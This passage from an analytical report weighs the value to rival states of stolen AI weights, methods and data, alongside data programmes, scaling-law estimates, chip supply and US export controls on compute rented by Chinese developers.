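If thieves had taken frontier weights twice by December 2025, and each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, there would be a 25% chance that neither had become public. If each had only a 10% chance, that would rise to 81%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent theft by clumsy attackers, but weak evidence against one or two thefts by a skilled state.

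Test results also make it unlikely that Chinese developers are releasing stolen frontier models. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were still four to eight months behind the best American ones on most of the broader tests, and a company that released the newest American weights under its own name would have closed that gap immediately. An intelligence service could still keep a stolen copy for its own use, and a developer could learn from stolen code without a sudden jump in its scores.

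### What each asset is worth to a thief

| Asset | Benefit | What the thief needs | What ends the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The full ability of the finished model, at once | Chips to run it | Better models |
| Code | Less work on its own training systems | Engineers and suitable hardware | New hardware and model designs |
| Algorithmic secrets | More capability from each later training run | Chips and staff to train models | Publication, rediscovery or a better method |
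| Datasets, tasks and graders | Material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A strong base model and chips to train it | Models that already solve the tasks |

According to *AI Security Priorities*, an adversary that stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate looks too high for a Chinese developer, unless American companies' unreleased models are much further ahead than their public ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its trend line suggested it would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in a little over five months. Stealing Mythos Preview that day would have saved Moonshot about five months, and stealing it in February, when Anthropic's staff first had access, would have saved about ten. Theft could more plausibly save years for a developer that is already years behind.

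The advantage also shrinks quickly. The frontier usually advances 14 ECI points a year, so a stolen copy that nobody improves is 7 points behind after six months. However, a competent thief would improve it, and weights are a good starting point for further reinforcement learning. The thief could also generate as many complete reasoning traces as its chips allow, which would bypass the new defences against distillation, and could remove the model's safeguards.

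Model weights would be most valuable once AI does most AI research. The *SL5 Standard* is intended mainly for developers approaching that point, when a model's value comes more from internal research than from sales. A thief could then use a stolen copy to help build its next model, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, although the thief's chip supply would limit how much research the copy could do.

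Algorithmic secrets stay useful for longer because they apply to the next model as well as the current one. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much to a developer as doubling its training chips. But stealing it saves the developer only the time it would have needed to find the method on its own, and the leading American companies are so closely matched that few methods can have given any of them a long lead.

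Training tasks are the hardest to value. A developer with a strong base model and plenty of chips could start using them almost immediately, particularly if it also had the graders. A developer with neither the model nor the chips would have nothing capable of learning from them. The tasks also become less useful as a model improves, because reinforcement learning gains nothing from a problem that the model solves on every attempt.

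A thief's priorities should therefore depend on its plans. An intelligence service that wants to break into networks next month would benefit most from weights, while a developer planning its next two models may gain more from methods and graders.

### Hiring, publication and open weights

Much of the knowledge about AI methods spreads without theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. RAND counted 44 ways they could leak.

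American courts have been reluctant to treat ordinary recruitment as theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI. In an amended complaint, xAI focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and alleged that OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning.

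Lin dismissed that version for good on 15 June. She considered it routine to ask candidates about past work and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they did so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI says Li never worked there and it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is still suing separately, denies wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. Days earlier, Apple had sued OpenAI with similar accusations about planned devices rather than AI models.

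The ruling leaves companies free to hire one another's researchers and discuss their experience. This probably helps keep American developers close together, though nobody has measured by how much. Skilled people also move to China. Baidu recruited Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, to run its AI work in 2017. He later founded MiraclePlus, which has backed several of China's most promising start-ups. Ding could have offered Zhisuan his skills and general experience without taking any files.

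A recruited engineer is in some ways more useful than a stolen document. Engineers can explain why a method failed the first time, adapt it to different chips and keep solving problems after the document is out of date. But they forget details and may know only one part of a large system. A company can fill more of these gaps by hiring several people from the same team.

Developers in every country can use published research and open-weight models. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights and an account of how it trained the model, so others could study the method and build on the result. Most of China's leading models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are closed, so most of the frontier-class models that developers can lawfully download now come from China. A Chinese developer can start from the best model that a domestic competitor has released, but it can't download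 the newest Claude or GPT. Stealing American weights would give it the last several months of American progress and whatever American companies have built but not released.

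## Studies of the data that governments and companies hold

A rival state also has its own data. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China's data would put it ahead. He wrote that in an age "where data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia". CSET's *Messier than Oil* quotes this line to dispute it.

Many people shared Lee's view. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, ranked China first for data but the United States first for talent, research, development and hardware. RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) described a common worry among American experts that data now mattered more than elite researchers and fast computers. Chinese experts thought their country's large population and lax privacy controls gave it a lasting advantage.

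### The claim that China has more data

In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan replied that a country's data should be judged on depth, quality, diversity and access as well as quantity, and he compared China and the United States on all five. WeChat, China's main messaging service, had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. Chinese companies knew more about each user, because people in Chinese cities paid, ordered meals and rented bicycles by phone. They could also get footage from public cameras. American records were more accurate, and more of them were machine-readable. American companies also had more varied users, whereas a system trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

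According to the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, Sheehan rated the United States and China equal on quantity of data, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. He admitted that his scoring was fairly subjective. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the newspaper that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was also helping opponents of privacy laws in the United States.

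CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the advantage in any one military application of AI goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Commercial data seldom helps, because military systems work in very different conditions. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of CSET's work, gives the example of a self-driving tank on shelled ground, for which data from civilian traffic would be useless.

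Lee's argument suited the AI of 2018, when many of the best-known products recommended purchases or recognised faces. Language models instead learned mainly from public text, which developers in any country could collect. Every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Sheehan had warned that if reinforcement learning proved widely useful, user data would become less valuable and chips and researchers more valuable, which is largely what happened.

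Public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage, because the leading developers have used most of it. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the U.S. Congress, says that companies and institutions hold the scarce data, in industrial records, paid databases and machine readings. China may have a great deal of this data, so a narrower version of Lee's claim could still be right.

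### Police video and facial recognition

Facial recognition provides the best evidence for Lee's view. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* whether police video helped Chinese companies develop software for ordinary customers. A company that wins a police contract may gain access to footage it couldn't buy. It can then reuse the footage, or a program trained on it, in a product for shops. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

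Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. They then searched a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public-security contracts that involved at least one of these companies. To measure output, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that each company had registered with the government. A neural network sorted these by intended customer, with a median accuracy of 72%.

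The researchers could not see how much footage each company received, so they instead used the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the local authorities had bought. They classed a contract as data-rich if the area had more cameras per resident than the median, and as data-poor if it had fewer.

They then compared each company's output before and after its first police contract, and compared that change between the two groups. In simplified form, their model is

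commercial programs released so far = company effect + period effect + *b*(*T*) + *r*(*T*) × *R*,

where *T* is the time since the contract, and *R* is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-poor one. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the period effect removes national trends such as new subsidies. A data-poor contract already brings money, reputation and political connections, and *b* measures the gain that follows it. The additional gain from a data-rich contract is *r*.

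After three years, *b* was 5.8 programs and *r*, the extra gain, was 1.9, or 20.2% of output before the contract. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for *r* of about 0.8 to 2.9. The extra gain was 1.0 after one year but 0.5 after 18 months, when it was indistinguishable from zero. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more programs for government use, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

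The two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the companies that won data-rich contracts would have grown faster anyway. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, counted only contracts outside a company's home province, and controlled for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area.

One of their supporting arguments conflicts with their own summary table. They write that companies with data-rich contracts had less capital than those with data-poor ones, $13 million against $61 million. The table gives $35 million against $20 million, which would mean that the better-funded companies got the richer data. The main comparison doesn't depend on this argument.

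The study is good evidence that government data can help an industry, but the result may not apply to general models. Police and shops use cameras for nearly the same task, so the same footage can train systems for both, whereas street video is of little use for training a language model in law or programming. Police footage was also exclusive, while most text for pretraining has been on the open web. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese companies only with one another, and they counted programs without measuring their quality. They suggest their result could extend to health records and satellite data, where governments also hold far more than companies do.

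### What more text buys

For language models, a formula gives a rough idea of what additional text is worth. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data.

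Multiplying the data by a factor *k* multiplies the third term by *k*^(−β). Hoffmann and colleagues printed a value of 0.28 for β. With 10% more text, the data term is then 1.1^(−0.28), or 97.4%, of what it was, a cut of about 2.6%. Twice as much text cuts it by about 18%. Later estimates of β are higher:

| Estimate | β | Cut in the data term from 10% more text | Cut from twice the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
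| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 2.6% | 18% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023, on a different body of text | 0.353 | 3.3% | 22% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.366 | 3.4% | 22% |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, 2026 | 0.34 | 3.2% | 21% |

The second row comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula with α and β set equal. The third comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart. It found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the printed formula fit even worse. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) used 235 points from the same experiments, so its estimate is not independent of the one in the third row.

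A higher β doesn't necessarily make more text more valuable. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With their original unrounded numbers, the data term for Chinchilla is 0.142 out of a total loss of 1.92, and doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.025. With the numbers from Besiroglu and colleagues, the data term is 0.075, and doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.017. In both cases, doubling the text removes about 11% of the loss above *E*, and adding 10% more text removes less than 2%.

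A country with somewhat more text than its rival would therefore gain little. Using the extra text also takes compute, since by the 6*ND* rule, training the same model on twice as many tokens takes twice as many operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should increase weights and tokens in roughly equal proportion, so a country with plenty of text but few chips can't make good use of the surplus.

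A developer that is short of text can also repeat what it has. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026), the more expensive data becomes, the more a developer should favour a smaller collection and more passes over it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond some point repetition does harm, and the compute is better used on a larger model. A common rule allows four passes, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projects that this holds only for models of about three billion weights with an ordinary amount of text, and that larger models should make fewer.

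All these formulas are risky to apply to frontier models, which are far larger than the models in the experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting software caused part of this spread. The formula is less reliable for exact predictions than for the general pattern that each doubling of the text brings a smaller gain.

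### Rare data and the market for it

The formula treats every token equally. That may be a fair approximation for a large mix of web pages, but it is a poor guide to the value of specialised data. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set for R1 had a few billion tokens. Adding that much text to ten trillion tokens of pretraining data would shrink the data term by about 0.02%, but fine-tuning on those examples improved a Qwen model's mathematics much more than reinforcement learning alone did.

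The examples were so useful because they showed how to work through a problem. The web has plenty of finished proofs, reports and programs, but few records of the false starts and corrections that led to them. Specialised data also has to suit the model's current ability. A model learns nothing by trial and error from a task it always fails, but it could learn from an easier version of the same task.

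The most valuable data today is mostly data that someone has to produce on purpose. Doctors, lawyers and engineers write model answers and the marking schemes that graders use. Programmers build training tasks, such as a broken program with tests that a correct repair must pass. Developers also save records of AI agents at work, including each command, its result and whether the job succeeded. Coding logs show which suggestions a programmer kept, changed or threw away.

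Agent records and coding logs are created when people use a model, so a company with many professional customers can collect more of them. Chinese developers lose some of this data by publishing their weights, because customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't have to send any logs back. The developers still get logs from their own apps and online services.

Expert work is expensive. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, which is roughly the cost of training a frontier model. Spending across the whole market is higher, since Mercor has competitors and some developers hire experts directly. A state could afford this, but it would also need people who know which tasks the next model can learn from.

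*The Data Crunch*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, suggests that chips may become less scarce over the next five years and that competition could then depend on access to important, high-quality datasets. It recommends that American trade negotiators seek access to other countries' data. Trade deals could help developers obtain hospital or factory records, but developers can already hire foreign experts without a deal.

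### State programmes in China and the United States

China has done more than any other country to turn data into something companies can trade. In 2020 it declared data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in 2023 it set up a National Data Administration. Companies can list datasets for sale on official exchanges, and since 2024 they have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. The administration is also working with 26 ministries on datasets for AI, with a standard for judging whether a dataset measurably improves a model.

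Liu Liehong, who heads the administration, reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" datasets by September 2025. At four bytes per token, that much text would be 125,000 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times a pretraining set of ten trillion. Most of it must therefore be video, images and machine readings, so the total is a poor guide to how useful the data is for language models.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that trade on China's data exchanges was still small and the data was often poor. Shenzhen's exchange, one of the largest, handled about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) in 2023, while estimates of the whole Chinese data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. Chinese local governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, more than the 363,521 on the American government's site, but 85% of the data on Chinese government platforms was incomplete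 in 2023. In June 2026 Beijing stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because the data was unlikely to earn much.

China's technology giants are reluctant to list their own data because they regard it as a competitive advantage and remember the government's crackdown on their industry after 2020. So the state has had the most success with its own agencies and state-owned companies, while some of the data most useful to AI developers stays with competing private companies.

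China's prospects look better in robotics. Its factories already use many robots, which produce records of physical work that nobody can collect from the web, and the state has paid for centres where people train humanoid robots by demonstration. If general capabilities depend on machines that act in the physical world, as some Chinese researchers believe, this data could become very important, though it is much less useful for a model that writes programs.

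The American counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that uses the national laboratories' supercomputers to train AI models on federal scientific datasets. China's exchanges are meant to get organisations to trade their data, whereas the Genesis Mission starts with research data that the American government has already paid for. That data should suit models for physics, materials or biology, but it probably matters less for general models, except where experimental results can serve as the answers to training tasks.

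Some critics think the United States should not copy China's methods at all. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, warned before the Genesis Mission began that pooling government data endangers privacy, security and democratic accountability. The warning applies more to records about citizens than to laboratory measurements.

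### Ukraine's battlefield data

In January 2026 Ukraine announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system built with the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian developers can train military AI on rare data from the front. Its first purpose was to help detect and intercept enemy drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom*. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, but public documents don't specify who has rights to the data or on what commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026).

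In March Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered the country's allies access to its battlefield data as well. He described millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). Britain became the first foreign partner in August, through a separate platform called Avengers AI Labs. The platform holds images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, and some of the images are infrared. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

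Mukhina (2026) reported in September, in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, that up to 12 British companies can train models on the frames. At 30 frames a second, five million frames is less than two days of video from one camera. The frames are valuable because they show real equipment under fire, which few armies could film in peacetime. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that armed forces should compete in their ability to collect and process data and build models from it, rather than just racing to deploy AI. Ukraine has had to develop that ability during the war.

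The frames never leave Ukraine's platform, so the British companies can't resell them or have them stolen. This lets Ukraine share the data with one ally and still have something to offer the next. Ukraine may not keep all the benefit, because a model trained on the frames retains some of the information in them. Similarly, a Chinese facial-recognition company can reuse a program trained on police video without keeping the video.

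## Computing power as the limit on what copied knowledge can do

A developer needs chips to use anything it copies. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading American ones, and since November 2026 the United States has been trying to cut off their access to many of the chips they rent abroad.

### Whether a developer can keep up with a tenth of the compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch considered three ways to make up for such a gap: inventing better methods faster than the leaders do, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the output of their models. Only invention could put a follower ahead, but the other two could bring it close enough for a later invention to do so. Each narrows the gap only if it saves the follower more compute than it saves the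 leader, since a method that halves the compute everyone needs would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

A shortage of chips may encourage invention. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. A company with small training runs also loses less when an unusual idea fails. But Epoch thinks the leaders probably invent faster. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind most language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch adds that Google and OpenAI produced most of the big advances, including the first reasoning models. This last point is partly circular, because breakthroughs attract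 the money to buy more chips.

Replication can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

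Epoch considers training on the leaders' outputs the most useful of the three, but its estimate of the saving, several-fold and probably less than tenfold, leaves part of the gap open. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result in months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, it estimated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in compute should put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes about half of that gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. These figures fit a simple rule,

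lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(*R*),

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, after adjusting for any savings that only the follower gets. At *R* = 16 the lag is 13 months. Distillation reduces *R* to 4 and the lag to 6.5 months. A tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 11 months, or a little over four with distillation. By this rule, a follower gets ahead only if *R* falls below 1, so it needs either more chips than the leader or methods that the leader doesn't have. Efficient methods of China's own would shorten the lag as well, so distillation may deserve less credit than the institute gives it.

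The first of two good objections to Epoch's conclusion is that a breakthrough could cut the computing power needed by more than a factor of ten, which Epoch doesn't rule out. However, to overtake American companies with such a method, a Chinese developer would have to keep it secret at least until it had trained a model, and most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and often their methods. Once American companies adopted the method, they would regain the full benefit of their advantage in chips.

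The other objection is that Epoch compared Anthropic with two start-ups, but a state could pool a whole country's chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, in clusters large enough for frontier training. That is about a third of all the compute China can use for such training, and roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project with all of it would therefore have had about three times as much compute as Anthropic had a year earlier. But it would have taken every other Chinese developer's chips, ended the competition between them, and left little compute for the wide adoption of AI, which is Beijing's main priority in its plans.

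### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned a smaller share of the total, just over 5%, at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Neither figure includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

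The American share of new compute has been growing. It was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduced Epoch's data. The United States also leads in spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's largest four.

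In April, Epoch AI guessed that the gap in compute had not changed much, and that this was why the gap in capability had stayed roughly constant. Later figures make that explanation less convincing, because the American share of compute rose while Chinese models stayed some months behind. The new chips may not have affected released models yet. Many are also used for other work, since Epoch found that the top developers use only part of the world's AI compute. National shares are therefore a poor guide to the gap between two laboratories.

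Chip stocks are a better guide to how much work a country can do with its models. Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but thought that the larger American stock of chips would still be a great economic and strategic advantage. The prediction about models failed on Epoch's index, but the argument about total compute doesn't depend on it, because a copied model saves the cost of training but still needs chips for every answer it gives.

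### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs China's most powerful AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, with total output expressed as the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak operations per second (4-bit numbers) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
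| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| All AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but its chip offers about the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. Running a model for customers often depends on memory speed, so Chinese chips may be more competitive for that than for training.

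Memory also limits Huawei's production. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before an American ban in December 2024 or have smuggled since. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, has started making a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

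Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system links 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though distant chips may have to wait for each other's data. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Chinese companies may still succeed in training advanced models on Chinese chips despite that failure. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 comes close to the frontier, software will look like a smaller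 obstacle than it did with R2, but the shortage of chips will remain. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The American and Dutch governments also stop ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, from selling them to China. Chinese developers have continued to get American chips by buying permitted models, smuggling, and renting.

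In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than any Chinese chip. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing in effect blocked the imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that wanted the best possible model next year would probably have taken the chips, so the decision is some evidence that Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of a short race to AGI. Chinese companies did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are normally used for games and design, and they fall just below the American limits.

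Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give the estimate some support, since in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Renting was easier, because American rules barred companies from selling the best chips to China but did not clearly stop Chinese customers from using them abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, since sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Estimates of how much of their compute Chinese companies rent range from a fifth (ChinaTalk)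 to nearly a third (*Jensen Huang is back*, The Straits Times).

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Foreign data centres now need an American licence to give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, even through an intermediary. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

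The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The exemption could be hard to police because a data centre's largest Chinese tenant may both run such a system and train language models. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require stopping more than half of rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be smaller than the delay in compute.

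### The tightening of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its new defences against distillation on 12 October, OpenAI reported similar results in November, and the rule on rented chips followed within weeks. The autumn is therefore a natural experiment, a change that researchers can study but did not control. However, the defences and the chip rule came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

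The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source said this was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases are usually about six months apart, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, and it has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Tencent has also warned of delays.

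The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Zhipu's original delay became public, which suggests that the rule did not cause it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but the Reuters report it relied on, carried by The Business Times, linked the chip rule only to possible further delay. Customers may have lost some rented compute before the rule, since Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. GLM-5.5 is also very large, at about three trillion weights, and ordinary engineering problems, which a company would rather blame on the US government, could have delayed it.

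The gap estimates that rose in November are even harder to interpret, since one was a forecast and another came from an index that had just changed its tests. Even if a careful measurement showed that Moonshot had fallen three months further behind, the loss of chips could account for all, some or none of that, because Moonshot also lost access to distilled data.

Comparing companies that depend on different things would help. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have done more work with Huawei's chips (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Anthropic accuses all four of distillation. In July, ByteDance told its staff to stop distilling, but it still rents chips abroad.

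| | Relies heavily on rented chips abroad | Has done more to adapt to Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accused of recent distillation | Moonshot, Alibaba | DeepSeek, Zhipu |
| Told staff to stop distilling | ByteDance | |

If ByteDance falls further behind after February while DeepSeek keeps pace, the loss of chips is probably the main cause. If DeepSeek slips and ByteDance doesn't, the loss of distilled data is the better explanation. Five companies make a small sample, and ByteDance has a large stock of Nvidia chips, so the result would be suggestive at best. Licences could provide a cleaner comparison if the Commerce Department approves some companies and refuses similar ones.

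The kind of model that falls behind can also help show whether lost computing power or blocked distillation is responsible. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the later training behind intermediate releases, whereas losing remote compute mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind flagships. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. If such updates keep improving at the old pace while new flagships arrive late, chips are the likelier cause. Weaker updates from a developer that still has its chips would suggest that distillation had mattered more. To tell, researchers would need to run the same private tests before and after the restrictions.

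### When China could close the chip gap

The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to make nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share measures self-sufficiency, and a country can reach 90% simply by losing access to foreign chips. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply would raise that to only about 11%.

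The rule of 3.25 months per doubling gives a lag of nearly 22 months for an output of 1% of Nvidia's, before counting any effect of distillation. This overstates the lag for China as a whole, because China has other chipmakers and keeps the American chips it already owns, and because Nvidia sells to customers worldwide. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The same rule then gives a lag of about nine months, even if Nvidia's output stops growing in 2028.

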